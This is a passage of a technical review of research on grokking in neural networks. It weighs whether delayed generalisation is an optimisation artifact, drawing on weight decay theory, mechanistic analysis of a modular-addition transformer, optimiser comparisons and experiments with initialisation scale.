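In a neural network, weight decay can keep changing the model after it has fitted the training set. Suppose a linear model that should learn to add three numbers outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$, so the right weights are (1, 1, 1). If the only training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, any weights that add up to 3 fit it perfectly. The weights (3, 0, 0) fit it, but they give 3 for 1 + 2 + 3.

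The gradient of the training loss is the same for all three weights, so it raises or lowers them together and never reduces the differences between them. Weight decay does reduce them, because it shrinks all the weights by the same percentage at each step, and the gradient then restores their sum. The weights move along the plane of perfect fits towards (1, 1, 1), while the training loss stays level at a small value where the gradient and weight decay balance.

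*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) also uses three-number addition as an illustration. In four runs from different starting points, the weights first moved to the plane of zero training loss, then went directly to the point on that plane where they were smallest. The paper argues that, in general, once a network has memorised its training set, weight decay moves it in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest without leaving the set of perfect fits. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) likewise describes weight decay as the main driver of the weights' movement after memorisation, because the training loss no longer distinguishes between solutions.

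The smallest weights that fit the training data are not always the right ones. If the training example were 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 instead, the smallest weights that fit it would be about (0.43, 0.86, 1.29), which give 2.57 rather than 3 for 1 + 1 + 1. Weight decay explains why a model keeps changing after it fits the training data, but whether its answers improve depends on the data and the model.

### Three stages in ridge regression

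For ridge regression, Xu and colleagues prove that the whole sequence occurs. Their student is a linear function of $m$ features with weights $\theta$, and it learns from $n$ examples whose answers come from a linear teacher. There are more features than examples, so the training inputs leave some directions completely unexplored. Xu and colleagues split the weights into a part $\theta_{\parallel}$ that affects the student's answers on the training set and a part $\theta_{\perp}$ that does not. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight penalty $\lambda$, the invisible part follows a simple rule:

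$$\theta_{\perp}^{(t)} = (1 - \eta\lambda)^t\,\theta_{\perp}^{(0)}$$

This formula does not include the training loss. The random starting values in $\theta_{\perp}$ add error to the student's predictions on new inputs, and only weight decay removes these values.

The proof has three stages. Training loss falls below a chosen level $\epsilon$ and stays there from a step $t_1$ onwards. Validation loss remains above a chosen level until at least a later step $t_2$. Gradient descent eventually converges to weights with a validation loss below $\epsilon$, provided that there are enough examples and the penalty is small enough. For features drawn from a normal distribution with variance $1/m$, and the same threshold $\epsilon$ for both losses, the bounds are

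$$t_1 \le \frac{\ln(14m\nu^2/\epsilon)}{2\eta\mu}, \qquad t_2 \ge \frac{\ln\!\big((m-n)\nu^2/(8m\epsilon)\big)}{2.02\,\eta\lambda}$$

Here $\nu^2$ is the variance of the starting weights, and $\mu$ is the smallest nonzero variance of the training inputs along any of their principal directions. The penalty appears only in the second bound. Halving the penalty doubles the guaranteed wait for generalisation without changing the guaranteed time to fit, so a small enough penalty makes the delay arbitrarily long. The delay grows only logarithmically with the size of the starting weights.

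The default experiment uses 100 examples, 1,000 features, a learning rate of 1, a penalty of 0.0001, starting weights with variance 1 and a threshold of 0.01. With these values, the formulas give an upper bound of 1,500 steps for $t_1$ and a lower bound of 12,000 steps for $t_2$. Calculating the validation loss directly gives a $t_2$ of about 23,000 steps.

The same equations describe the training loss during the delay before generalisation. Because of weight decay, it levels off slightly above zero, within about 2,000 steps at these settings. After that it is flat even on a logarithmic axis, while validation loss falls tenfold every 11,500 steps. The claim that training loss is still falling during the delay is therefore false for this model. This conclusion follows from the equations, so it doesn't depend on judging how flat a curve looks.

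The validation loss has no plateau. Xu and colleagues found that the long wait and late jump typical of grokking appeared when they counted an answer as correct if its error was below a threshold. The accuracy threshold can therefore explain the shape of the curve in a model where training loss does not explain the delay.

In the default experiment, the student can pass the generalisation threshold without learning the teacher's rule. The teacher's weight vector has length 1, and the inputs are so small that a student that always output zero would have an expected squared error of 0.001, a tenth of the threshold. Passing the threshold late therefore shows only that the random starting weights have decayed. The general theorem also covers feature maps for which always outputting zero would fail.

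The same reservation applies to the non-linear experiments. Xu and colleagues trained both layers of a network with 1,000 hidden units on 50 examples whose correct answer was always zero. The delay depended on weight decay, sample size, width and starting weights in qualitatively the same way as in ridge regression. They also trained only the output layer of a network with 10,000 random hidden units to imitate a single unit. In that experiment, larger starting weights widened the gap between the two losses but did not noticeably prolong the delay.

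Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose a similar formula for transformers:

$$T_{\text{grok}} - T_{\text{mem}} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_{\text{mem}}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{\text{post}}\rVert^2}$$

The two norms measure the size of the weights when the network has memorised and after it has generalised, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the optimiser shrinks them. For plain gradient descent, $\gamma$ is $\eta\lambda$. In 293 runs on modular arithmetic and a bit-counting task, the delay varied inversely with weight decay ($R^2 = 0.97$) and with the learning rate ($R^2 = 0.92$). In the 15 bit-counting runs, the weights ended up larger than at memorisation, and there was no delay. The formula is more useful for explaining how the delay scales than for forecasting a single run, where predictions made at memorisation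 were off by 35% on average. Its derivation assumes that the network is approximately linear in its weights near a perfect fit, but the paper's condition on width does not guarantee this for the networks in the experiments.

### What changes inside a transformer

Ridge regression does not show whether a network can find a real rule while its training loss is flat. Nanda and colleagues addressed this question by working out the algorithm their transformer had learned for addition modulo 113. The network, which has a single layer with four attention heads and 512 hidden units, converts addition into rotation around a circle.

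For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The embedding table represents $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, which is a position on a circle, and represents $b$ in the same way. The attention heads and hidden units multiply these values and combine them according to the standard identities, such as

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The output layer then gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit proportional to $\cos(w(a+b-c))$. The logit is highest when $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo 113, because adding full turns to an angle doesn't change its cosine.

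With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. At $k = 14$, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At $k = 35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. Summing the scores over several frequencies therefore widens the gap between the correct answer and the others, and this network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

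The evidence for this account is strong. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with that sum, test loss fell from 0.00000024 to 0.00000005, so most of what the sum leaves out was noise that increased the loss. Removing the five frequencies made the network perform worse than chance.

They then used the five frequencies to look back over the training run. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only these frequencies are kept in the logits, and indicates how far the rotation algorithm has developed. *Excluded loss* is the training loss with them removed, and indicates how well the network could still answer from memory.

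| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Settles slightly lower | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The middle row is the important one because it shows the network relying less on memorisation and more on the rotation algorithm while fitting its training set equally well. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during this phase and sharply during the next, when weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. The late jump in accuracy therefore came after the network had largely built the algorithm that made it possible.

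The training loss is slightly lower at the end. It settles where weight decay balances the pull towards larger logits, and the rotation algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation to reach a given loss. Nanda and colleagues therefore expect the loss to settle slightly lower with the algorithm, and they report that it does. The run is clear evidence that the algorithm formed while the training loss was level, but not that the loss stayed perfectly flat during the final jump.

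Comparisons between runs also count against the idea that the network was simply finishing its fit. The runs from all five random seeds finished memorising by around epoch 1,400 but reached the later phases at different times. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the network never generalised, and its excluded loss never rose. Dropout could replace weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights could not.

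Both of these loss measures require hindsight, because they depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses. The comparison with the final feature matrix in the kernel experiments has the same limitation. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan avoided it by fitting a separate ridge regression during training, using only the training pairs. In their 20 runs on addition modulo 31, where training loss varied by less than 8%, the regression passed 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. This means the information needed to generalise was available before the network's answers reflected it.

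They also prove that training loss can stay nearly flat while validation accuracy changes completely. The theorem applies to every prime $p$ from 101 upwards, for a wide enough network and a specially constructed training set that covers nearly half the addition table. Validation accuracy rises from zero to one while every training answer stays correct and the training cross-entropy stays within 0.0201 of $\log p$, the loss of a uniform guess. For $p = 101$, that limits the variation in training loss to about 0.4%. Because the split is artificial, the theorem does not show that this usually happens.

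Solutions that fit equally well can also differ in ways unrelated to particular frequencies. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* measures the volume of the low-loss region around a network's weights. On modular arithmetic, this volume shrank steadily throughout training, including while test accuracy was still on its initial plateau. The paper suggests that training finds large regions first because they are easier to hit, and that generalising solutions occupy much smaller ones.

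### A delay without weight decay

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because some networks generalise late without it. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* studies a network that learns a quadratic function by plain gradient descent, with no penalty on the weights. Given an input $x$ with $D$ entries, the target is $\frac{1}{2}(\beta \cdot x)^2$ for a fixed direction $\beta$, and the network computes

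$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[w_i \cdot x + \frac{\epsilon}{2}(w_i \cdot x)^2\right]$$

Training adjusts the $N$ weight vectors $w_i$. The constant $\alpha$ scales the output, and $\epsilon$ (used earlier for an error threshold) now sets how much of the network's response is quadratic.

For the network to generalise, its weight vectors must line up with $\beta$ and their linear contributions must cancel out. The vectors start in random directions, but the network can still roughly fit the training examples through small adjustments that leave its features almost unchanged, which is known as *lazy* training. Learning a quadratic function with these initial features takes on the order of $D^2$ examples, whereas *rich* training, which changes the features, needs only about $D$.

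A training set between these two sizes can therefore produce a delay. The network first fits the examples mostly with its linear part, which is useless for a purely quadratic target, and validation loss rises. After one to two thousand epochs, the weight vectors begin to line up with $\beta$, and validation loss falls. The network failed to generalise with 50 training examples, generalised late with 120, and learned without a delay with 500. The total size of the weights increased during late generalisation, which is the opposite of what the weight decay explanation predicts.

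Raising the output scale $\alpha$ lengthened the delay continuously, and lowering it removed the delay. With a large $\alpha$, moving the weights slightly changes the output enough to fit the training set, so the features barely change. With a small $\alpha$, the weights have to move further and the features change early. The experiments divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$, which keeps the initial speed of the output the same, so a slower start to training doesn't explain the longer delays.

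The same adjustment worked on handwritten digits and on a copy of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, where the delay vanished at $\alpha = 0.15$. In another experiment on that transformer, raising weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back. The paper suggests that weight decay speeds up generalisation by pushing the network out of lazy training.

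Training loss in the quadratic experiment is low during the delay, but not flat. The paper describes the early fit as imperfect and places the late learning after the training loss is "already low". With plain gradient descent and no weight decay, any late movement of the weights must lower the loss somewhat, so the loss in these experiments could fall throughout.

These results still count against the claim that delayed generalisation happens only because the training loss is still falling. If that were true, the output scale $\alpha$ should matter only by changing how fast the network fits the training set. But it also determines whether the network fits the training set with its initial features or with new ones. At very large $\alpha$, the network keeps its initial features and ends with a poor validation loss.

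Mallinar and colleagues dispute that a switch from lazy to rich training explains grokking in general. In their kernel machine, the features improved steadily from the first iterations, with no lazy phase. Most measures of feature learning in their neural networks also began to improve early, although the stripes formed late for addition and subtraction. They also argue that explanations based on the size of the weights fail, because a kernel machine generalises late without weight decay. A delay may have different causes in different models, so neither side's examples refute the other's account of its own experiments. The ridge regression results of Kumar and Sankaranarayanan raise the possibility that part of the delay comes from how the network uses its features, not from the features themselves.

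### The regularised objective may still be falling

Defenders of the artifact view can reply that the regularised objective is the right quantity to watch, and that it may keep falling while the training loss is flat. They are right about ridge regression. At the default settings of Xu and colleagues, the training loss stays below a millionth from about step 2,000 onwards. The weight penalty falls from about 0.03 at that step to about 0.0005 around step 23,000, when validation loss passes its threshold. Optimisation of the regularised objective is therefore unfinished during the delay.

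But this reply contradicts the original claim. Nearly all of the remaining fall in loss is in the penalty, so the network is no longer getting better at its training examples. Accepting the reply therefore means accepting that a model can keep improving on new examples long after it stops improving on its training set, which is what made grokking surprising.

An unfinished objective also doesn't explain why validation accuracy improves. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on 10% and 20% of the addition table with the same weight decay as in their main run, but these networks did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. The kernel machine is even harder to explain this way, because its coefficients are an exact solution at every iteration and it has no weight penalty left to reduce. Its feature matrix had not settled, but calling it "unfinished" for that reason means only that the model was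 still changing, which is true of any late improvement.

A better argument for the artifact view is that the gradient can keep changing the weights while the training loss stays flat. Weight decay multiplies every weight by the same factor, so on its own it would shrink the weights towards zero without changing their proportions. In the three-number example, a decay of 10% turns (3, 0, 0) into (2.7, 0, 0), which no longer fits. The gradient then adds 0.1 to each weight and produces (2.8, 0.1, 0.1), which fits again and is slightly closer to the right answer. The training loss is the same as before, but the improvement came from a gradient step. Late generalisation in such a model therefore depends on the gradient of the training loss, which restores the fit after weight decay disturbs it, even though the loss itself doesn't need to get any lower.

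## Whether poor optimisation causes the delay

The poor-optimisation claim blames the delay on bad choices made before training, which affect how far each gradient step moves the weights and where the weights start. "Poorly optimised" can mean at least four things: the network has not yet fitted its training examples, the learning rate or weight decay is badly chosen, the optimiser is malfunctioning, or training started from abnormal weights. A network can have one of these problems without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

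### Networks that have not fitted their training set

An optimiser comparison by Power and colleagues is evidence against the idea that slow networks are still fitting their training examples. They trained the same transformer on the composition of permutations with nine variants of Adam, which differed in learning rate, weight decay, batch size and added noise. Every variant reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 updates. Yet validation accuracy within the 100,000 updates allowed differed widely, even between variants trained on the same share of the table. The time needed to fit the training examples can't explain that gap. Differences in training loss might, because the variants were matched only on training accuracy.

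A network that never fits its training set has no generalisation delay, because the delay starts when the network fits that set. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Four of five two-layer networks generalised within 400,000 steps, but none of five four-layer networks did. They first suggest that the four-layer networks were stuck in a memorised solution, and later that strong weight decay had kept them from memorising at all. The second explanation is more plausible, since the results list no step at which these networks reached 99% training accuracy. With weaker weight decay, a higher learning rate and twice the width, all five four-layer networks memorised the training set and then generalised late.

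### Learning rate and weight decay

Poor optimisation settings can hurt generalisation. In the comparison by Power and colleagues, weight decay more than halved the training data the network needed, relative to most of the other variants. Pulling the weights towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, though less. The network generalised only when the learning rate was within a range of about one order of magnitude. The well-known division run had no weight decay, so its very long delay partly reflects a setting that Power and colleagues knew to be poor for generalisation. But the comparison measured accuracy within a fixed training budget, so it can't show whether good settings eliminate the delay or only shorten it.

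Manir and Rupa measured the delay between 99% training accuracy and 99% validation accuracy. They varied weight decay in a four-layer network trained by gradient descent with momentum, which accumulates recent gradients, and ran three seeds at each setting.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised | Mean delay in steps | Weight decay × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
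| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 and above | 0 of 3 | Training set not fitted | – |

The last column is nearly constant, so the delay again varies inversely with weight decay. Raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.001 cuts the delay almost ninefold, but at 0.002 the networks no longer fit their training set. At the best setting, the delay still averaged 26,800 steps over five runs, while networks of this kind typically fit the training set in about 2,000 steps.

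This is good evidence that tuning weight decay doesn't remove the delay in this set-up, but it doesn't show that every well-tuned network has one. The sweep kept the learning rate fixed and tried no weight decay values between 0.001 and 0.002. Manir and Rupa also deliberately chose a small training set, because networks with more data generalise without the characteristic delay.

The transformer results show that small samples can mislead. With three seeds, a weight decay of 5 looked best because its mean delay was 24,000 steps, compared with 44,000 at a weight decay of 1. With five seeds, the mean delay was 50,800 steps at both values.

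They also conclude that the transformer needs weight decay 5,000 times stronger than the other network, but the raw values are not comparable. The transformer uses AdamW, which shrinks the weights at each step by the learning rate times the weight decay, or 0.5% here. The other network uses gradient descent with momentum of 0.9, which increases the effect of that product about tenfold, to 0.03%. By this measure, the transformer's weight decay is about 17 times stronger.

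Some choices unrelated to the optimiser change the delay. With identical optimiser settings, the mean delay was 45,600 steps for networks using GELU, a smooth activation function, and 196,800 steps for those using the more common ReLU.

Increasing weight decay doesn't always improve tuning. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* tested a grid of learning rates and weight decays on half of the addition table. The networks that generalised within 10,000 steps mostly had small values of both. Oscillations in the training loss over the first 400 steps followed a similar pattern across the grid, so tuning may have some of its effect well before the wait for generalisation begins.

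### Changing the optimiser

If the delay occurs because AdamW is a poor optimiser for these tasks, a better one should remove it. The usual candidate is Muon, a 2024 optimiser for weight matrices. An ordinary update moves a matrix mostly in a few directions, and Muon rescales the update so that all directions have about equal strength. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold, 2025) compared Muon with AdamW on modular arithmetic and related tasks. Validation accuracy reached 95% after an average of 103 epochs with Muon and 153 with AdamW. Muon took about a third fewer epochs, but both figures are counted from the start of training, so they don't isolate the delay.

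Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, tested which part of Muon speeds up grokking. Muon equalises the size of each update across directions and multiplies the update by a factor that depends on the shape of the matrix. On addition modulo 97, with 40% of the table used for training, Muon first reached 95% validation accuracy after 1,856 steps on average and AdamW after 2,372. Muon took 1,744 steps without the shape factor and 3,088 with the factor but without equalised directions, so the speedup comes from equalising the directions. On subtraction, full Muon was slower than AdamW, taking 8,925 steps compared with 5,850, and it failed in one of five runs, while AdamW never failed.

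Wang also tested a range of learning rates, with four seeds each. The table gives the step at which validation accuracy first reached 95% and the step from which it stayed at or above that level for the rest of training.

| Learning rate | AdamW, first reached | AdamW, stayed | Muon, first reached | Muon, stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 6,750 | 7,633 | 5,481 | 5,481 |
| 0.001 | 2,381 | 6,044 | 1,856 | 4,744 |
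| 0.003 | 838 | 7,769 | 881 | 6,631 |

Raising AdamW's learning rate tenfold makes the network first reach 95% validation accuracy eight times faster, a much larger gain than switching to Muon. But the network doesn't reach lasting generalisation any sooner, because its accuracy keeps falling back below 95%. Someone who recorded only the first time it reached 95% would wrongly conclude that tuning had removed most of the delay.

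Muon is faster than AdamW, but it also reaches a different solution. When the networks first got to 95%, the largest singular value of their weight matrices was about 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. AdamW concentrated the embeddings in a few frequencies, like the five that Nanda and colleagues found, while Muon spread them almost evenly.

Other methods produce larger gains. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that its modified gradient descent reached high accuracy on modular addition and multiplication after a few epochs, much earlier than ordinary gradient descent. Results like this show that the length of the delay is not fixed by the task alone.

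### Loss spikes under Adam

A more literal version of the artifact view is that the optimiser breaks down late in training and grokking is a by-product. Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained a transformer on modular division with Adam and no weight decay, much as Power and colleagues had. Once the network had fitted its training set, its final-layer weights grew rapidly while the features from earlier layers hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, the weights stopped growing, and the features changed quickly. This slingshot cycle repeated several times. Without explicit regularisation, late generalisation happened almost only at the onset of slingshots.

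Barron and colleagues trace the spikes to Softmax Collapse. While well-fitted examples have no gradient, Adam's running estimate of the gradient's typical size decays. When some of these examples slip back below the rounding threshold, their gradients return and Adam divides them by a tiny number. With the settings of Thilak and colleagues, the first step after a long absence is roughly

$$\eta\,\frac{0.1\,g}{0.14\,\lvert g\rvert + \epsilon}$$

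where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is the returning gradient, and $\epsilon$ is the constant in Adam's denominator. If $g$ is 0.000001 and $\epsilon$ has its usual value of $10^{-8}$, the weight moves by 66% of the learning rate, which is almost a full-sized step for a minute gradient. If $\epsilon$ is $10^{-5}$, it moves by only 1%. When many weights take such large steps at once, the network jumps. Liu, Cao and colleagues observed these spikes in every model they tested except one, the image network ResNet18. They interpret the spikes as kicks that let training resume in a different region of the loss landscape.

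Thilak and colleagues tested whether slingshots are linked to grokking by raising $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the slingshots disappeared and the network did not generalise within 500,000 steps. Gradient descent with momentum produced neither slingshots nor generalisation in 1.5 million steps at any of three learning rates.

In the $\epsilon$ experiment, a larger $\epsilon$ suppresses the spikes but also shrinks every other step that Adam takes with a small gradient, so the network may have failed to generalise because its weights had almost stopped changing. Barron and colleagues changed only the calculation of the loss gradient, and the spikes disappeared. They found that in networks with weight decay, the spikes had only slowed and worsened generalisation.

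Grokking also occurs under plain gradient descent, which doesn't rescale small gradients and so has no such failure. In *Grokking modular arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) trained two-layer networks with squared error and no regularisation, and their validation accuracy showed the same sudden late rise. The choice of loss probably matters here, because squared error has finite targets. Inflating the outputs without limit doesn't lower it, so the gradient doesn't fade in the way that makes cross-entropy so slow. Manir and Rupa's networks generalised late with cross-entropy under gradient descent with momentum, but they had weight decay, which the failed runs of Thilak and colleagues lacked.

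Thilak and colleagues themselves report an exception. When they normalised the final layer's weights and inputs, a network trained on division learned stably but still generalised late. With weight decay, their networks reached high validation accuracy quickly, although the training loss remained unstable.

The timing also counts against the malfunction as the cause of the delay. Slingshots coincide with the end of the delay, and in the runs without weight decay a smaller $\epsilon$ led to more slingshots and earlier generalisation, so the malfunction, if anything, shortens the delay. The rounding failures that Prieto and colleagues studied are different because they can stop generalisation altogether.

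### Oversized starting weights

The best evidence that a training choice can create a delay comes from initialisation. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trained networks while holding the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) fixed at different values, and recorded the final training and test losses. The training loss was high when the weights were small and close to zero above a certain size. The test loss was lowest at an intermediate size and rose on either side.

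A network that starts with oversized weights can therefore fit its training set without its weights getting any closer to the size at which it generalises. Regularisation then has to shrink them before the network generalises. With weight decay, this delay follows the same pattern as the law of Truong, Truong and colleagues, but depends on the weights' starting size instead of their size at memorisation.

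This explains why the product of weight decay and delay was almost constant in the sweep by Manir and Rupa, but it fits the absolute time less well. In one of their runs at the best setting, the typical weight fell from 0.209 at the start to 0.0225 when the network generalised. At 0.03% per step, that fall would take about 7,400 steps, but the network took about 28,000. Presumably the gradient of the training loss kept pushing the weights back up.

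Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used this explanation to produce delays on ordinary data. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the starting weights. The network fitted the training images quickly but improved on new ones much later. A film-review classifier that started with weights six times the normal size fitted 1,000 reviews within 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000. A network that predicted a property of molecules started with weights three times the normal size, and its test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000, even without weight decay. None of these tasks showed a delay when training started from standard weights.

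They did the reverse on modular addition, nearly removing the delay. A transformer's weights normally grow while it memorises and then shrink below their initial size as it generalises. When they started the weights at 0.8 times their usual size and held them at that size, training and test accuracy rose almost together.

Unusually large starting weights can cause a delay, but networks trained on arithmetic show one even with standard weights. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark acknowledge that enlarging the weights seems artificial and doesn't explain this difference. They suggest that arithmetic depends far more on learned features than digit recognition does. With poor features, a network still classifies about 95% of new digits correctly but does no better than chance on unseen sums. On their account, a starting weight size that suits poor features is too large for good ones, so standard weights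 can delay learning in arithmetic just as oversized weights do in other tasks.

Having weights of the right size is not enough by itself for a model to generalise. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (Hidajat, Stoll and An, 2026) compared transformers with matching weight sizes. Those that gave too little attention to the tokens that determine the answer did not generalise.

### Features and the final layer

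The MNIST delay is now the clearest case of a delay that researchers attribute to the training recipe. *Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) splits each network into an encoder, which turns an input into features, and a readout, the final linear layer that turns features into logits. It tracks the two parts separately with three main measures.

The simplest test is a *linear probe*. Researchers freeze the encoder, train a new readout on the same training examples with strong weight decay, and compare its test accuracy with the original network's. If the new readout is much more accurate, the features were adequate and the old readout was limiting test accuracy.

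Their second measure, the *critical dimension*, describes how well the features separate the classes. They project the features onto random directions and find roughly how many are needed for a linear boundary to separate two classes half the time. A lower number means better features. The third measure estimates how quickly a fresh readout would begin to learn from the current features. They calculate it separately for training and test examples, and a large gap means the features suit the training examples better than the test examples.

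For the MNIST delay, Chou and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 images with starting weights six times the standard size. While test accuracy was stuck, the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose, so the features were getting worse. The gap between training and test accuracy was also much larger for the network than for the probe, which means the network's readout had overfitted. Test accuracy eventually reached only about 80%. Chou and colleagues contrast this with a support vector machine, a standard classifier that they say easily reaches nearly 98%, though a fair comparison would train it on the same 1,000 images.

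With standard starting weights and 10,000 images, the delay and the warning signs both disappeared. Chou and colleagues conclude that the recipe caused the delay, and the evidence supports that. But they changed the starting weights and the amount of data together, so the experiment doesn't show which was responsible. *Omnigrok* had already found that more data can remove the delay even when the starting weights are large. Training one network with enlarged starting weights on 10,000 images, and another with standard weights on 1,000, would separate the two effects.

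The pattern was different on modular addition, permutation composition and the 40-bit task that Prieto and colleagues used. Chou and colleagues trained a transformer and a simpler network on each task, with three seeds. The critical dimension fell gradually throughout. Between 20 and 80% of its total fall on training examples, and between 5 and 50% on test examples, happened before test accuracy began to rise. The third measure showed the largest advantage for training examples during the wait, and this gap closed as the networks generalised. In these tasks the features were improving while test accuracy was flat. Chou and colleagues take this as evidence against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay nearly fixed until the late rise in test accuracy.

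They also trained versions of these networks without a delay. Most of these versions had more training data as well as different settings, but the transformer that learned addition had the same 3,797 training pairs and the same weight decay in both versions. In the delayed version, the final layer started at twice its standard scale and the effective learning rate was 0.0005. In the version without a delay, the final layer started at 0.3 times its standard scale and the learning rate was 0.0033. Changing only the optimisation settings therefore removed this delay, even though the features in the delayed version had been improving during it.

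### Which delays deserve the name

The MNIST delay is the one most reasonably called an artifact. It requires an unusual training recipe, the network's features deteriorate instead of improving, and no similar delay appears in ordinary training. It is an artifact of the recipe rather than the measurement, because the network does perform badly on new digits during the delay.

In runs with Adam and no weight decay, the timing of the late rise in validation accuracy can be an optimisation artifact. Rounding and the value of $\epsilon$ help determine when a slingshot occurs, and neither has anything to do with the task. Slingshots don't explain why the network fails to generalise before then. The division curve that first showed grokking may well come from such a run, so its delay is a poor guide to how long networks usually take to generalise.

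"Optimisation artifact" is a poor description of grokking in arithmetic networks with standard starting weights and well-chosen weight decay. The delay before these networks generalise is more than ten times as long as the time they take to fit the training set, and their features improve during that delay. Optimiser settings also don't fully determine whether a network generalises, since the mirror-preserving split used by Tian and colleagues stopped generalisation without any change to the optimiser.

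A fixed weight size or a different optimiser can nearly remove the delay, so defenders of the claim can reply that weight decay was the wrong thing to tune. These delays are avoidable, but the slower networks did well by the usual standard of lowering the training loss. Hidajat and colleagues give a reason why lowering it quickly may even be a cause of the delay. They prove that, with the other weights held fixed, the gradient that reaches a transformer's attention scores is at most proportional to the square root of the training loss. When later layers memorise the training set quickly, attention therefore gets very little signal for learning which parts of the input to use.

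### Comparing runs at equal training loss

Researchers could settle individual cases by training the same network with good and bad settings and comparing validation accuracy at the same training *loss* instead of the same step. For example, the well-tuned run might reach a training loss of 0.001 at step 2,000 and the badly tuned run at step 50,000. If validation accuracy is about 30% in both runs at that loss, and they match again at a loss of 0.0001, bad tuning only slowed the network down along the same path, and the delay is an artifact of slow optimisation. If the accuracies are instead 95% and 5%, the settings led to different solutions that fit the training set equally well, and unfinished fitting can't explain the difference.

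The two runs should use the same data split and starting weights, as the compared runs do in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a study of how the learning rule affects which solution a network finds. To test whether the size of the starting weights causes the delay, both runs can use the same random weights multiplied by different factors. If good settings are defined as those that lower the training loss fastest in pilot runs, the result may be hard to reconcile with the poor-optimisation claim. Weight decay often slows the fall in training loss, so it could count as bad tuning under this definition even though it shortens the delay.

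Equal losses can be misleading if one network's loss is low because of logit scaling, so the runs should also match on the loss after rescaling. Spikes can make a run cross the same loss several times, so the comparison should use every crossing.

A variation of this comparison starts both networks with identical weights, and therefore identical training loss. The experimenter copies the badly tuned network when it first reaches 100% training accuracy, then trains one copy with the old settings and the other with the new ones. If the copy with the new settings generalises much sooner, the next step is to compare the two again at equal, lower training losses. The experiment tests whether better settings can end a delay that has already begun, rather than whether they can prevent one.

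Of the experiments described here, the fixed-size runs in *Omnigrok* come closest to this control. In all the runs above a certain weight size, training loss was close to zero, while test loss kept rising with weight size. This suggests weight size affects generalisation in ways that training loss doesn't capture. But the runs compare the end points of separately trained networks, and training losses that all look close to zero could still differ tenfold. Repeating the runs with training losses matched on a logarithmic scale, and including the delayed run, would test whether weight size has this effect.

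## Late generalisation in language and reasoning tasks

Networks with similar training loss can generalise very differently on a language task, which counts against the view that late generalisation is only unfinished fitting. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained a small transformer on a grammar task from 50 random seeds. Training loss followed much the same curve in every run, as did accuracy on new sentences of the familiar kinds. But on sentences that require the intended grammatical rule, some runs ended at 0% accuracy and others at 100%, even with the same mixture of training sentences. The paper states no tolerance for how closely the losses agreed, so this isn't quite the matched comparison proposed above.

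Most of the evidence from language comes from artificial tasks like this one, whose vocabulary has only 72 words. A few studies look for something similar in language models trained on real text.

### Saturation on new sentences

Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers on three tasks. Two of the tasks use English sentences, with 100,000 training examples each. In one of these, question formation, the network turns a sentence such as "the cat that doesn't swim does climb" into a question. The structural rule moves the main verb's auxiliary and gives "does the cat that doesn't swim climb?". A rule based on word order moves the first auxiliary and gives the ungrammatical "doesn't the cat that swim does climb?". Both rules fit all the training questions.

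Tense inflection works the same way. The network has to put "the bird near the trees sang" into the present tense, choosing "sings" to match "bird" rather than "sing" to match "trees", the nearest noun. In bracket matching, the network reads strings of nested brackets of 20 types and has to predict the right closing bracket. The test strings open and close brackets in patterns that never occur in training.

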